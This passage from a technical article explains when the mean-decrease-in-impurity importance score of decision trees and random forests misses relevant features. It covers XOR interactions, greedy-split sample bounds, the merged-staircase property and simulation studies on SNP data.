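where m is the mean of Y in the node, and m_L and m_R are the means in its children. If the means are equal, the decrease is zero, however much the two distributions differ in other ways.

Suppose that X1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that Y is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when X1 = 0 and 3 when X1 = 1. The variance at the root is 5. Splitting on X1 gives children with variances of 1 and 9, each with half of the rows. Their average is 5, so the split does not reduce the variance. Yet X1 affects Y, which falls beyond ±3 in about 32% of rows when X1 = 1 and 0.3% when X1 = 0. If all other features are noise, X1 is the only relevant feature, and an infinite forest of fully grown regression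 trees gives it a score of zero.

Making Y discrete allows a direct comparison with entropy. Let Y be −1 or 1 with equal probability when X1 = 0, and −3 or 3 with equal probability when X1 = 1. The variances are again 5 at the root and 1 and 9 in the children, so a regression tree gives X1 no importance for this split. A classification tree using entropy on the same rows gives it one bit, because the entropy of Y falls from 2 bits to 1.

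Louppe shows that the results for K = 1 extend to any impurity that a split can never raise, if the definition of irrelevance changes to match. For variance, a feature is irrelevant if the mean of Y never depends on it, whichever other features are known, though Louppe points out that it may still affect the distribution of Y. The proof for higher K also carries over, because it requires only that gains are non-negative and that irrelevant features don't change the gains of other features. The guarantee then covers every feature that the mean of Y still depends on when all the others are known.

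A feature that affects only the spread of Y may therefore gain importance when another feature is added to the data. If X2 is the sign of Y in the discrete example, Y is either 1 or 3 whenever X2 is positive, and the mean of Y then depends on X1. At K = 2, X2 scores 4 and X1 scores 1. An analyst interested in spread can also use Y² as the target. Its mean is 1 when X1 = 0 and 9 when X1 = 1, so splitting on X1 lowers its variance by 16.

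Two-class targets do not have this problem. With the classes coded as 0 and 1, the variance is half the Gini index, and the mean determines the whole distribution.

### Two-way splits

The theorem assumes that each split creates one child for every value of the feature, but most programs split each node in two. They divide ordered values at a threshold and unordered categories into two groups. A feature with four values has three possible thresholds or seven possible groupings, and a path may split on it several times before only one value remains.

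Using two-way splits at random thresholds instead of multiway splits changes the scores. In an example from Louppe, X1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, Y is 0 when X1 = 0 and 1 otherwise, and X2 is a copy of Y. With multiway splits and K = 1, each feature scores 0.459 bits. With two-way splits at random thresholds, X1 scores 0.376 and X2 scores 0.542, because half of the thresholds drawn for X1 separate only the value 2 from the other two, which leaves some uncertainty that X2 may later remove. If the program always picks the best threshold, as random forests do, both scores return to 0.459.

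For discrete features, however, the guarantee still holds with two-way splits, and the proof needs only a small change. The path in the proof may now split on each of the other features several times before it splits on X, but those features have finitely many values, so the path still reaches a node where only X varies. At least one threshold or grouping of X then has a positive gain. The proof still requires that trees are fully grown, ties are broken at random and zero-gain splits are accepted.

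### Continuous features

This argument does not apply to continuous features, because a tree can split on the same one indefinitely. Each split narrows the feature's range but never fixes its value. The tree can therefore keep splitting on a continuous feature and never use a strongly relevant one.

Let Y = Z + (X1 XOR X2), where X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Z is uniform between 0 and 1, independent of both. With variance as the impurity and K = 3, only a split on Z has a positive gain at the root. The same is true in both children, where Z still varies over an interval of width one half, and at every level below. The tree therefore splits on Z without end, and X1 and X2 score exactly zero at every depth, although they account for three quarters of the variance of Y. If Z had finitely many values, the tree would eventually exhaust them and split on X1 and X2.

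A smaller K prevents this. At K = 2, a node has a one-in-three chance of considering only X1 and X2, so almost every path eventually splits on one of them. Random forests for regression traditionally consider a third of the features at each node, but scikit-learn's version considers all of them by default.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analyses MDI for continuous features and two-way splits, with variance as the impurity measure. He counts a feature as relevant if the mean of Y depends on it, so his theory does not cover features that change only the spread of Y. At any depth, the scores and the average variance left in the leaves add up to the variance of Y. The sum of the scores divided by the variance of Y is therefore the tree's R², the share of variance it explains.

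For further results, Scornet mostly assumes that the trees are consistent, meaning that the variation of the mean of Y within each leaf shrinks to zero as depth grows. The trees for Z + (X1 XOR X2) violate this assumption because the XOR term keeps its full variance of 0.25 in every leaf. Consistency determines only the total of the scores, so a feature can still score zero in a consistent tree if splits on it don't reduce impurity and later splits on the feature it interacts with receive all the credit, as in XOR.

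The strongest result concerns additive models, where the mean of Y is a sum of continuous functions of one feature each, and the features are independent and uniform. Scornet proves rather than assumes that these trees are consistent, and shows that each feature's score approaches the variance of its term. Trees that are deep enough therefore give every relevant feature a positive score, and all trees give the same scores in the limit. For a linear model with coefficients α_j, the score of feature j approaches α_j²/12.

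The depth needed to detect a feature depends on the other features. In a linear model, the best split halves the range of the feature with the largest α_j² times its squared width in the node. For Y = 4·X1 + X2, the tree must halve X1 twice on every path before X2 can tie with it. At K = 2, trees of depth 2 therefore give X2 a score of zero, although its score in the limit is 1/12.

When features interact, how credit is divided between them depends on the tree. One of Scornet's models multiplies the features together. With two features and a mean of 4·X1·X2, both play the same role, and a tree may split on either first. If the root splits on X1, that split lowers the variance by 1/4, and the two splits on X2 below it together lower it by 5/16. The feature split second gets 1/16 more credit, and this difference remains however deep the tree grows. Averaging over many trees can even out the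 two scores.

Correlation can produce much larger differences. In another of Scornet's models, the mean of Y depends equally on X1 and X2, and also on an independent third feature. X1 and X2 are uniform over a row of small squares along the diagonal, and with 32 squares their correlation is about 0.999. A tree can split only on X1 until the two features are independent within each cell. In the limit, X1 then scores about 0.333 and X2 about 0.00008. X2 is strongly relevant, but its score counts only the variation that the splits on X1 leave unexplained.

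## How much data and how many trees are needed to find a feature

The theorem on strongly relevant features assumes unlimited data and infinitely many trees. In a finite sample, a path from the root to a leaf soon runs out of rows. If the features are fair bits, each split roughly halves the rows, so a path in a tree grown on n rows makes only about log₂ n splits, or about 20 for a million rows. In a table with thousands of features, most features therefore don't appear on a given path.

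### Why a greedy tree cannot tell X1 from noise

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out how many rows greedy trees need. They consider d independent fair bits, coded as −1 and 1, and a numerical target Y whose mean f depends on only s of them. In this coding, XOR is the product X1·X2, up to sign.

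When impurity is measured by variance, splitting on a feature lowers it by the node's variance times the squared correlation between that feature and Y in the node. So the algorithm picks the feature most correlated with Y. For Y = X1·X2, every feature has a true correlation of zero with Y until the path has split on X1 or X2. Sample correlations differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√n, and those of X1 and X2 vary in the same way as those of the noise features. Adding rows shrinks all of these correlations together, which doesn't make X1 easier to distinguish from the noise features, so the first split is in effect a random draw from the d features.

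*Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) has a short proof that the first greedy split is also random for an XOR pattern in two continuous features. A greedy depth-2 tree therefore almost always makes errors on data that the best depth-2 tree classifies perfectly.

For d features, Tan and colleagues prove that the path of a given row splits on X1 or X2 with probability at most

2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1).

With 1,000 features and 32,768 rows, this is 3.4%. Raising the bound to one half would take more than 10⁷⁴ rows. The proof compares the tree with trees grown on slightly altered data, a technique called coupling:

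1. Delete the column X1. Y is now a fair coin whatever the other features are, so X2 is just another noise column. The remaining d − 1 features are interchangeable, and each path splits on a random selection of them.
2. A path makes at most log₂ n + 2 splits on average, so it includes X2 with probability at most (log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1).
3. Deleting X2 instead of X1 gives the same limit for X1.
4. Now take the full data, and suppose that a path splits on X1 before any split on X2. The score of each split depends only on one feature and Y, so X2 has had no influence so far. The path in the data without X2 is the same up to this node, and it splits on X1 here too. If X2 comes first, the path in the data without X1 splits on X2.
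5. A path in the full data can therefore use X1 or X2 only if one of the two altered paths does, and the two probabilities add up to the bound.

A path that splits on neither feature gives the same prediction for all four combinations of X1 and X2, so its expected squared error is at least the variance of f. So if n is at most 2^(δ(d−1)/2 − 2), a greedy tree's expected error is at least 1 − δ times that variance. Averaging many trees barely reduces this error, because the forest's prediction for a row depends on X1 and X2 only through the few trees whose paths use them. For XOR without noise, the corresponding lower bound for a forest is 1 − 2δ times the variance.

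The argument also works for the noisy-parity example with many noise columns added. Without X1, X2 is unrelated to both Y and X3, just like the noise. The trees find X3 easily, but with 1,000 noise columns and 32,768 rows, a path again uses X1 or X2, which are both strongly relevant, with probability at most about 3.4%.

### The merged-staircase property

Every function of features coded as −1 and 1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of features, each with a coefficient. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022), a study of neural networks, introduced a condition on these terms. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one feature that no earlier term contains.

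The function x1 + x2 + x1x2x3 has the property because its terms add x1, x2 and x3 one at a time. The function x1x2 lacks it because its only term adds two features at once. The function x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 also lacks it because its last term adds both x3 and x4.

Tan and colleagues prove that this property almost exactly separates the functions that greedy trees can learn from a modest sample from those that they cannot:

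- Without the property, the expected error of greedy trees and forests stays above a fixed level unless the number of rows grows exponentially with d.
- With the property and generic coefficients, a single greedy tree needs only about 2^s·log d rows, and its error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 2^s/n. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles log d.

The second result requires generic coefficients because terms can cancel inside a node. The function x1 + x2 + x1x2 + x2x3 has the property, but in the node where x1 = −1, the x2 and x1x2 terms cancel and leave −1 + x2x3, which is XOR again. Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution cancel exactly with probability zero.

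Generic coefficients guarantee a condition called sufficient impurity decrease, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2022. It requires that, in every node where f still varies, at least one feature has a squared correlation with f no smaller than a fixed λ > 0. With enough rows, the algorithm can then distinguish a relevant feature from noise at every step.

A tree can succeed without this condition if it never creates the problematic node. The function x1 + 2x2 + 2x1x2 + x2x3 also reduces to XOR where x1 = −1, but a tree that considers every feature splits on x2 first, and no terms cancel after that split. A tree in a random forest may still create the problematic node if x2 is not among the candidates drawn at the root.

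Totally randomized trees, which give every relevant feature a positive score when data is unlimited, do worse in this setting. They choose splits without using Y, so each path splits on about log₂ n randomly chosen features. They need exponentially many rows to predict any function of a few features well, even one with the merged-staircase property.

The data contain the information that greedy trees miss. Finding the depth-s tree with the lowest error among all possible trees needs only about 2^s·log d rows, whether or not the property holds. But an exhaustive search for that tree takes about n·d^(2^s) operations, whereas growing a greedy tree of the same depth takes about n·d. Some programs search more than a greedy tree does, but not exhaustively. GUIDE, a tree program by Wei-Yin Loh, tests pairs of features when it selects a split, so it can find XOR but not the parity of three bits.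 Testing all products of up to k features takes about n·d^k operations per split.

On real tabular data, greedy splitting usually loses much less accuracy than it does on XOR. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on average, and by as much as 10 on some datasets. The paper's own method searches thoroughly near the root and splits greedily further down, and it recovers almost all of the loss. But a small accuracy gap doesn't rule out a missed feature, because other features may partly replace it.

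### Weak single-feature signals

Adding even a tiny effect of X1 alone to an exact XOR gives the function the merged-staircase property, so Tan and colleagues also prove a version of their result for weak signals. In f = αx1 + x2 + x1x2x3, the property depends on the term αx1, because without it the last product would introduce x1 and x3 together. For this function, a greedy tree's error stays high until the number of rows reaches about 1/α² or a number exponential in d, whichever is smaller.

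The proof uses a second coupling, between data generated with the weak term and data generated without it. If Y has normally distributed noise of variance σ², two datasets of n rows, one of each kind, can be generated together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − √(nα²/4σ²). When they are identical, a tree makes the same splits on both, so it fails with the weak term if it fails without it. For α = 0.02 and σ = 1, the datasets can be identical with probability at least one half for up to 2,500 rows.

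Weak signals also arise in ordinary rules. Suppose f is 1 if ten features all equal 1, and 0 otherwise. At the root, each feature has a squared correlation of only 1/1,023 with f. After a split on one feature, this rises to 1/511 for each of the others on the side where the split feature equals 1, and it keeps rising further down that side. For a rule with s features, greedy trees need on the order of 2^(2s) rows, while the best tree needs 2^s, ignoring smaller factors. With ten features, that is about a million rows compared with about a thousand.

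Trees can also miss the effect of a single feature. If a tree can split only at the midpoint of a feature's range, it finds no signal in sin(πx1) for x1 between 0 and 1, because the curve has the same mean on both sides. Ordinary trees avoid this problem because they can split at other thresholds.

### From prediction error to importance scores

The theorems of Tan and colleagues concern prediction error, but the bound on paths also limits importance scores. MDI adds up the decrease in variance from each split on X1, weighted by the share of rows that reach the split. A path splits on a two-valued feature at most once, so these shares sum to the share of rows whose path uses X1. A split can't decrease variance by more than the node's variance, which for XOR is at most the variance of Y. If 3% of rows follow paths that use X1, its score is therefore at most 3% of the variance of Y.

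The bound on paths applies to new rows, so it does not directly cover MDI, which counts training rows. The same symmetry argument works for training rows if their average depth replaces log₂ n + 2.

In simulated XOR data with 10 to 50 features, Tan and colleagues measured the share of paths that split on X2. This share fell as they added features, and prediction error rose.

Requiring a minimum gain for each split can make a feature's importance score exactly zero. In their positive result for functions with the merged-staircase property, Tan and colleagues set this minimum above the gains that noise produces by chance. A tree grown this way on pure XOR will usually not split at all.

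Without a threshold, X1 and X2 need not rank below the noise features. In the few branches where a tree happens to split on X1, X2 determines Y completely. If X2 is a candidate at the next node, the tree splits on it and removes all the remaining variance. Over many trees, these splits could raise the average importance of both features above that of a typical noise feature, even when the forest predicts badly.

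Whether a forest reveals the right features is therefore a separate question from whether it predicts well. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) studies the first question directly, but assumes that the features are independent and that each belongs to at most one interaction.

The coupling proof does not cover boosting either, because each boosted tree depends on every split in the earlier trees, including those off the path being followed. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) describes convergence guarantees for XGBoost's greedy algorithm as an open problem.

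### Neural networks on the same data

Abbe and colleagues found that the merged-staircase property also matters for two-layer neural networks in the mean-field regime, where the network is very wide and training takes very small steps. With a number of samples proportional to d, these networks learn functions that have the property, except in degenerate cases, and fail to learn functions that lack it, such as XOR.

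Other training methods do not have this limit. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer network trained with standard stochastic gradient descent learns XOR from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. This method repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The network uses ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

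Such a network can learn XOR because each unit combines all the features from the start. Early in training, the adjustment to a unit's weight on X1 is roughly proportional to its weight on X2, and vice versa. Small random starting weights on the two features therefore reinforce each other and grow exponentially in many units, while the weights on noise features do not. In a second phase, the units that have learned the signal also gain larger output weights, which speeds up their growth until they dominate the network. A greedy tree has no equivalent process because it scores X1 without reference to X2.

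According to Tan and colleagues, Kou and colleagues (2024) showed that a variant of gradient descent learns the parity of k bits from about d^(k−1) samples. Glasgow cites an earlier algorithm by Abbe and two co-authors (2023) that learns XOR from about d samples, but it trains the layers separately and requires knowing which directions in the input space correspond to single features. In the table, "best tree" means the tree with the lowest error on the sample, and the entries omit constants and most logarithmic factors.

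| Target | Greedy tree | Best tree | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged-staircase function of s features, generic coefficients | 2^s·log d | 2^s·log d | d |
| XOR | exponential in d | log d | d |
| Parity of k bits, k > 2 | exponential in d | 2^k·log d | d^(k−1) |

Greedy trees have the advantage in the first row, since log d is far smaller than d. In the other two rows, a network can learn a function that a forest trained on the same data misses. The network then relies on X1 and X2, while almost no path in the forest uses either. A feature's low split score in a forest is therefore weak evidence that a network trained on the same data doesn't use the feature.

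The comparison depends on how the network is trained. Glasgow notes that networks whose weights barely move from their starting values need about d² samples for XOR. The theorems also assume independent fair bits and leave the constants unspecified, so they do not determine how many rows a particular network needs.

### Trees that see only a few features

If each tree is grown on a small random subset of the features, less data is needed but more trees are. Suppose a table has 1,000 binary features and 10,000 rows, and each tree uses ten features. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations of values, so a fully grown tree can split on nearly all ten along every path. If X1 and X2 are both among them, the tree finds their XOR. But only one tree in 11,100 uses both, so their importance averaged over all trees is close to zero.

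Sutera and colleagues calculated how many trees it takes, on average, for every relevant feature to get a positive score in at least one tree. They assumed unlimited data, with all q features as candidates at every node, and compared drawing a new random subset for each tree with carrying forward every relevant feature found so far.

The amount of data and the number of trees needed vary with how the relevant features depend on one another. In a chain, the first feature is informative alone, and each later feature is informative only once all the earlier ones are known. In a clique, each feature is informative only when all the others are known. With variance as the impurity measure, the features in x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 form a chain, and those in x1x2x3 form a clique.

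For a chain of r features out of p, the expected number of trees with fresh subsets is a product,

(p/q) · ((p−1)/(q−1)) · … · ((p−r+1)/(q−r+1)),

because one tree must contain the whole chain. Carrying features forward turns the product into a sum of the same r fractions, minus r − 1. These are the expected numbers of trees for 10,000 features, of which each tree sees 100:

| Relevant features | Chain, fresh subsets | Chain, carried forward | Clique, fresh subsets | Clique, carried forward |
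|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,100 | 200 | 30,300 | 10,302 |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 301 | 5.67 million | 1.05 million |
| 4 | 106 million | 403 | 885 million | 108 million |
| 5 | 11.1 billion | 506 | 126 billion | 11.2 billion |

In a chain, each feature found makes the next one detectable, so the number of trees needed grows almost linearly with r instead of exponentially. In a clique, finding the first feature still requires a tree that happens to contain every member. Carrying found features forward speeds up only the search for the remaining ones, so it reduces the total number of trees by at most a factor of about r.

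Sutera and colleagues derived these formulas by assuming that a tree splits on the same feature in every node at a given level. This assumption makes the counts too low for chains and too high for cliques, but it changes them by the same proportion for both ways of filling the places.

Carrying features forward slows the search when every relevant feature is informative on its own, because the features already found take up places that could go to new ones. With 50 such features, the expected number of trees needed rises from 448 to 757, and with 90 it rises from 506 to 2,797.

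The composition property rules out features that are uninformative individually but informative together. Sutera and colleagues prove that in strictly positive distributions with this property, the features needed to reveal another one form a chain at worst, so cliques cannot occur. For such data, a few hundred or a few thousand trees may be enough in cases where fresh subsets would require billions.

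With finite data, even noise gets a positive importance score, so the algorithm must test a feature before carrying it forward. Sutera and colleagues added an artificial noise column and kept only features that scored higher than it in at least 95% of the trees where they appeared. In one comparison on real and artificial classification problems, each tree used a tenth of the features, with up to half of those places reserved for features already found. On seven datasets, accuracy was significantly better than with a fresh subset for each tree. It was similar on five and worse on one. The largest gain was on the artificial dataset madelon, where accuracy rose from 67.3% to 84.5%.

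## Simulations in which the relevant features are known

In simulated data, researchers decide which features affect the target, so they can check whether an importance score finds them. They can also test ordinary programs on a few hundred rows, a case the proofs do not cover. However, many of these studies measure prediction error but not importance.

### Pure interactions and prediction error

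Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, tested forests on a continuous version of XOR. In the model with the largest failure,

Y = 10(X1 − ½)(X2 − ½) + X3 + X4 + X5 + X6 + noise,

where the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The product is positive when X1 and X2 lie on the same side of ½, and neither feature affects the mean of Y on its own. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true mean of Y, over 100 datasets of 500 rows. With tuned settings it was 0.518 for random forests and 0.151 for Interaction Forests, a variant that can split on two features at once.

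The study did not compute importance scores, but its errors allow some inferences about them. A model that learned the other four terms perfectly but ignored the interaction would have an error of 0.694, the variance of the interaction term. The random forests' errors were low enough that they must have captured at least a quarter of that variance. Their trees therefore split on X1 and X2, so both features would have had positive MDI scores. All six features are relevant, so the simulation can't show whether X1 and X2 would have scored higher than noise features.

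More data reduces the error of random forests only slowly. With a million rows, their error was still larger than that of Interaction Forests with 5,000. With unlimited data and K = 6, trees would never split on X1 or X2, as in the earlier example of Z + (X1 XOR X2). In a finite sample, trees start to split on X1 and X2 once the gains from the other four features are as small as gains that arise by chance.

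Considering all six features gave the lowest error at every sample size, even though a smaller K forces some splits on X1 and X2. A likely reason is that these forced splits tend to fall near the edge of the feature's range. When a feature has no effect of its own, the best-looking threshold is usually there, because a few unusual rows can produce a large difference in means. Splitting X1 at 0.5 gives X2 a slope of 2.5 in one child and −2.5 in the other, compared with 1 for each of X3 to X6. But splitting X1 at 0.02 gives X2 a slope of only 0.1 in the child that keeps 98% of the rows, so the next split is unlikely to use X2.

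### Splitting on two features at once

Interaction Forests draw several pairs of features at each node and choose cut points for them at random. For each pair, the program tries seven ways of dividing the node in two:

- a split on either feature alone (two ways);
- one quadrant, such as low X1 with low X2, against the other three (four ways);
- two opposite quadrants against the other two (one way).

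The program keeps the division with the largest decrease in impurity. The last type of division is XOR. In the noisy-parity example, if the program draws the pair X1 and X2, an XOR split at the root removes the full bit of uncertainty, whereas a split on X3 removes 0.531 bits. The credit for an XOR split belongs to both features together, so scoring each feature requires a rule for dividing the credit.

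Random Split Random Forests keep ordinary splits but choose them two levels at a time. The algorithm splits a node on a random feature at a random point, then makes the best ordinary split in each child. It tries several random first splits and keeps the result with the largest total decrease over both levels. A deeper version uses random splits at every level but the last, so it can find interactions among more features.

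For noisy parity, splitting first on X1 and then on X2 removes 1 bit of impurity, while starting with X3 removes 0.531 bits. With enough random starts, every tree therefore begins with X1 or X2. X1 and X2 then average 0.5 bits of MDI each, and X3 scores zero, whereas ordinary forests rank X3 first at every K.

Blum and colleagues report these mean squared errors for 500 rows of data, with settings chosen by cross-validation. The fourth method, extremely randomized trees, differs from random forests by drawing candidate cut points at random.

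| Mean of Y | Features | Random forest | Extremely randomized trees | Random Split Random Forests | Interaction Forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10(X1 − ½)(X2 − ½) + X3 + X4 + X5 + X6 | 6 | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.190 | 0.154 |
| 5(X1 − ½)(X2 − ½) + 5·X3 | 10 | 0.235 | 0.190 | 0.197 | 0.172 |
| −2 sin(πX1X2) + 2 sin(πX2X3) | 10 | 0.697 | 0.395 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| −2 sin(πX1) + 2 sin(πX2) − 2 sin(πX3) | 10 | 0.460 | 0.372 | 0.472 | 0.431 |

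The last two models use correlated features, and the final one has no interactions. On that final model, the new splitting methods perform about as well as random forests, so they lose little accuracy when there are no interactions to detect.

In the second model, the interaction term has a variance of 0.174. When Blum and colleagues raised the number of features to 30, all four methods had errors above that, between 0.209 and 0.251, so the errors give no evidence that any of them learned the interaction. Both new methods still depend on drawing the right features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and 30 random starting splits include X1 or X2 only about 6% of the time.

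In *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests*, Donick and Lera (2020) built forests that choose a parent split and its two child splits jointly. These forests predicted better than greedy ones only when the data contained both XOR-like patterns and a lot of noise, and performed similarly otherwise. They also did not measure importance scores.

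### Importance scores for interacting genes

Geneticists have tested importance scores directly, using SNPs as the features. SNPs are positions in the genome where people differ by a single letter, and each is coded 0, 1 or 2 for the number of copies of the rarer letter a person has. Winham, Colby and colleagues (2012), in *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data*, simulated datasets of 500 people with a disease and 500 without, with between 10 and 1,000 SNPs. They grew 5,000 trees for each dataset, with K set to a tenth of the number of SNPs. If k SNPs affected the disease, they counted each of those SNPs as detected when its score was among the k highest.

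In one of their models, a person has the disease if the following sum is above the median:

0.8·X1 + 0.8·X2 + 1.5·X3 + 1.5·X4 − 1.5·X3·X4 + noise.

An extra copy at X3 changes the sum by 1.5(1 − X4), which averages 1.5(1 − 2f) over people, where f is the frequency of the rarer letter. The average effect of X3 is 1.2 when f is 0.1, which is more than the 0.8 of X1, but only 0.6 when f is 0.3. Detection rates followed this average effect. At f = 0.3, the forests detected X1 and X2 more often than X3 and X4, even though X3 and X4 together explained more of the disease. Adding SNPs to the data also reduced detection of X3 and X4 faster than detection of X1 and X2.

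Winham and colleagues then simulated a pure interaction between two SNPs that together explained about 1% of the variation in the disease. With more than 10 SNPs, the detection rate was near zero for MDI and for several versions of permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled. A random ranking would place a given SNP in the top two of 100 2% of the time, so the scores did about as well as chance. With 10 SNPs, K was 1, the setting where the theory gives every relevant feature a positive score. But raising K to half the number of SNPs did not improve detection in the larger datasets, so K was not the main reason for the low detection rate there.

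Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, reported better results. They simulated 1,000 people with 100 SNPs, of which two interacted, five had separate effects and 93 were noise. With 500 trees, K = 50 and moderate effects, MDI almost always placed both interacting SNPs in the top seven, while permutation importance did so less often. Detection was lower at K = 10, roughly the default for 100 features, and low for both measures with 2,500 SNPs.

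The simulations by Wright and colleagues included a model they call "interaction only", but its two SNPs are not a pure interaction. In one version, the risk of disease is 35% unless a person carries the rarer letter at both SNPs, in which case it is between 44% and 72%. If the rarer letter has a frequency of 0.4 and the genotypes occur in the usual proportions, people with 0, 1 and 2 copies at the first SNP have average risks of 35%, 42% and 50%. Each SNP is therefore informative on its own, and a greedy tree can find either one without the other.

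The same distinction may explain an earlier, more favourable result. *Screening large-scale association study data* (2004), by Lunetta and colleagues, found that forests ranked interacting SNPs considerably better than standard tests of one SNP at a time, even with hundreds or thousands of SNPs. Winham and colleagues point out that the SNPs in those simulations had strong individual effects, and that the comparison used a relatively weak test. In their own simulations, forests rarely did better than logistic regression on single SNPs when the data contained more than 10 SNPs.

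A high score also doesn't show whether a feature acts through an interaction. Wright and colleagues tested three scores designed for pairs of features, and all three were more likely to rank a pair highly if the two features had separate effects than if they only interacted.

### Noise features with many values

A feature with many possible cut points has more chances to fit noise. Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015), in *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, cite Strobl and colleagues' (2007) finding that such features systematically get higher MDI scores.

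The size of this bias is easy to calculate for one multiway split. If an irrelevant feature has m values among the n rows of a node, splitting on it removes on average a share

(m − 1)/(n − 1)

of the variance of the target. In 500 rows, this is 0.2% for a feature with two values and 3.8% for one with 20. In a node of 30 rows, the shares are 3% and 66%. A column of row numbers removes all the variance, because each row gets its own child.

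Two-way splits reduce the bias toward features with many categories but do not remove it. A tree can divide 20 unordered categories into two groups in 524,287 ways. If the feature is noise, the best of these splits reduces the target's variance, on average, more than 12 times as much as the single possible split on a two-valued noise feature. With 500 rows, a relevant two-valued feature needs a correlation of about 0.15 with the target to produce the same reduction. If its correlation is smaller, the tree will often split on the noise feature instead, which raises the noise feature's importance score.

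Some corrections change how the tree chooses splits. Janitza and colleagues describe a type of forest that uses hypothesis tests for this, which removes the advantage of many-valued features but takes much longer to run. Others keep the trees and change the score. For a numerical target, MDI can be written in another form:

MDI(X) = average over rows of Y · c(row),

where c(row) is the total change in the tree's prediction for that row due to splits on X. Ordinary MDI uses the training rows, whose values of Y also determined the predictions, so even a split on noise appears to help. Debiased MDI computes the average over the rows that the tree's random sample left out. For a noise feature, the changes in prediction are then unrelated to Y, and the score is close to zero on average.

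MDI+ is a more general correction. A feature's MDI in a tree measures the fit of a linear regression of Y on the tree's splits on that feature. MDI+ replaces this regression with a regularised one, which limits overfitting, and measures its fit on rows not used to estimate it. It can also add the original feature to the regression, which helps when the true relationship is smooth.

Corrections of this kind remove importance that noise features gained by chance, but they do not restore it to a feature that the trees never used. In the noisy-parity example, the splits on X1 do not change any prediction in the tree that splits on X3, then X1, then X2, so X1 also scores zero there under debiased MDI.

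### Correlated features

Correlated features that carry the same information split the importance between them. Suppose the target has four classes given by two independent fair bits, A and B, and the table contains five identical columns for A and one for B. Although the two bits are equally informative, B scores 1 bit while each column for A averages 0.2 bits. If the table had only one column for A, that column would score the same as B. Unlike masking, this dilution can affect every feature in a group equally.

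Winham and colleagues measured the effect of correlation using 1,000 SNPs with realistic correlation patterns. Two SNPs affected the disease. In the strongly correlated case, each of these had a squared correlation above 0.95 with at least three other SNPs. The table gives the detection rates for the two SNPs.

| Correlation with other SNPs | MDI, separate effects | Logistic regression, separate effects | MDI, interacting effects |
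|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.08 and 0.26 | 0.21 and 0.33 | 0.02 and 0.16 |
| Weak | 0.78 and 0.79 | 0.73 and 0.76 | 0.52 and 0.42 |
| None | 0.73 and 0.70 | 0.75 and 0.76 | 0.31 and 0.31 |

Dilution explains at most part of the low rates in the first row. Logistic regression tested each SNP separately, so correlated SNPs could not lower one another's scores, yet its detection rates also fell sharply. When several SNPs are almost identical, chance determines which one scores highest. The forest's rates fell further, which is consistent with some additional loss from dilution. If detecting any close neighbour of the right SNP also counts, MDI's rates for separate effects rise to 0.29 and 0.58.

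*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction based on accuracy instead of impurity. To score a feature, the method first removes the features correlated with it among rows with the same target value. It then fits one forest with the feature and one without it, and takes the difference in accuracy. A second version divides all the features into correlated groups and removes the other features in the scored feature's group.

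The paper illustrates the method on measurements of wheat kernels from three varieties. One feature, compactness, is calculated from the kernel's area and perimeter. Its original permutation importance was close to zero, and the first version of the method raised it slightly. The length of the kernel's groove gained a lot of importance in the first version and none in the second. The correct scores for these real data are unknown, so the paper judges the results by whether they seem reasonable to someone who knows about wheat.

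The correction also measures something other than strong relevance. Apart from rounding, any two of area, perimeter and compactness determine the third, so none of the three is strongly relevant. The correction raises all three scores, which helps an analyst who wants to know what each feature could contribute if its substitutes were missing.

When the target is the XOR of two features, removing correlated features can hide a strongly relevant one. In the noisy-parity example, X1 and X2 always differ when Y is 1 and always agree when Y is 0. They are therefore perfectly correlated within each class, so if the method measures correlation class by class, it removes X2 before scoring X1. Without X2, X1 adds no information about Y beyond what X3 provides, so X1's corrected score is zero.

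### Deciding which scores are above zero

Because noise features also score above zero in a finite sample, an analyst needs a threshold.

Sutera and colleagues tested their method, which uses an artificial noise column, or random probe, on 50,000 features, 20 of them relevant. They grew each tree on 250 features in one setting and 2,500 in the other. Their algorithm accepted a feature once it had appeared in more than 10 trees and scored higher than the probe in at least 95% of them. In both settings, carrying accepted features forward to later trees gave a better F1 score, which combines the share of relevant features found with the share of accepted features that are relevant. They plotted these scores as curves and did not give a miss rate.

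The rule can select irrelevant features as well as miss relevant ones. If a noise feature had a 50% chance of outscoring the probe in each tree, independently of the other trees, it would outscore the probe in all of its first 11 comparisons with probability 1/2,048. About 24 of the 49,980 noise features would pass at that point, more than the number of relevant features. In practice, ties lower this figure, and chance correlations that persist across trees raise it.

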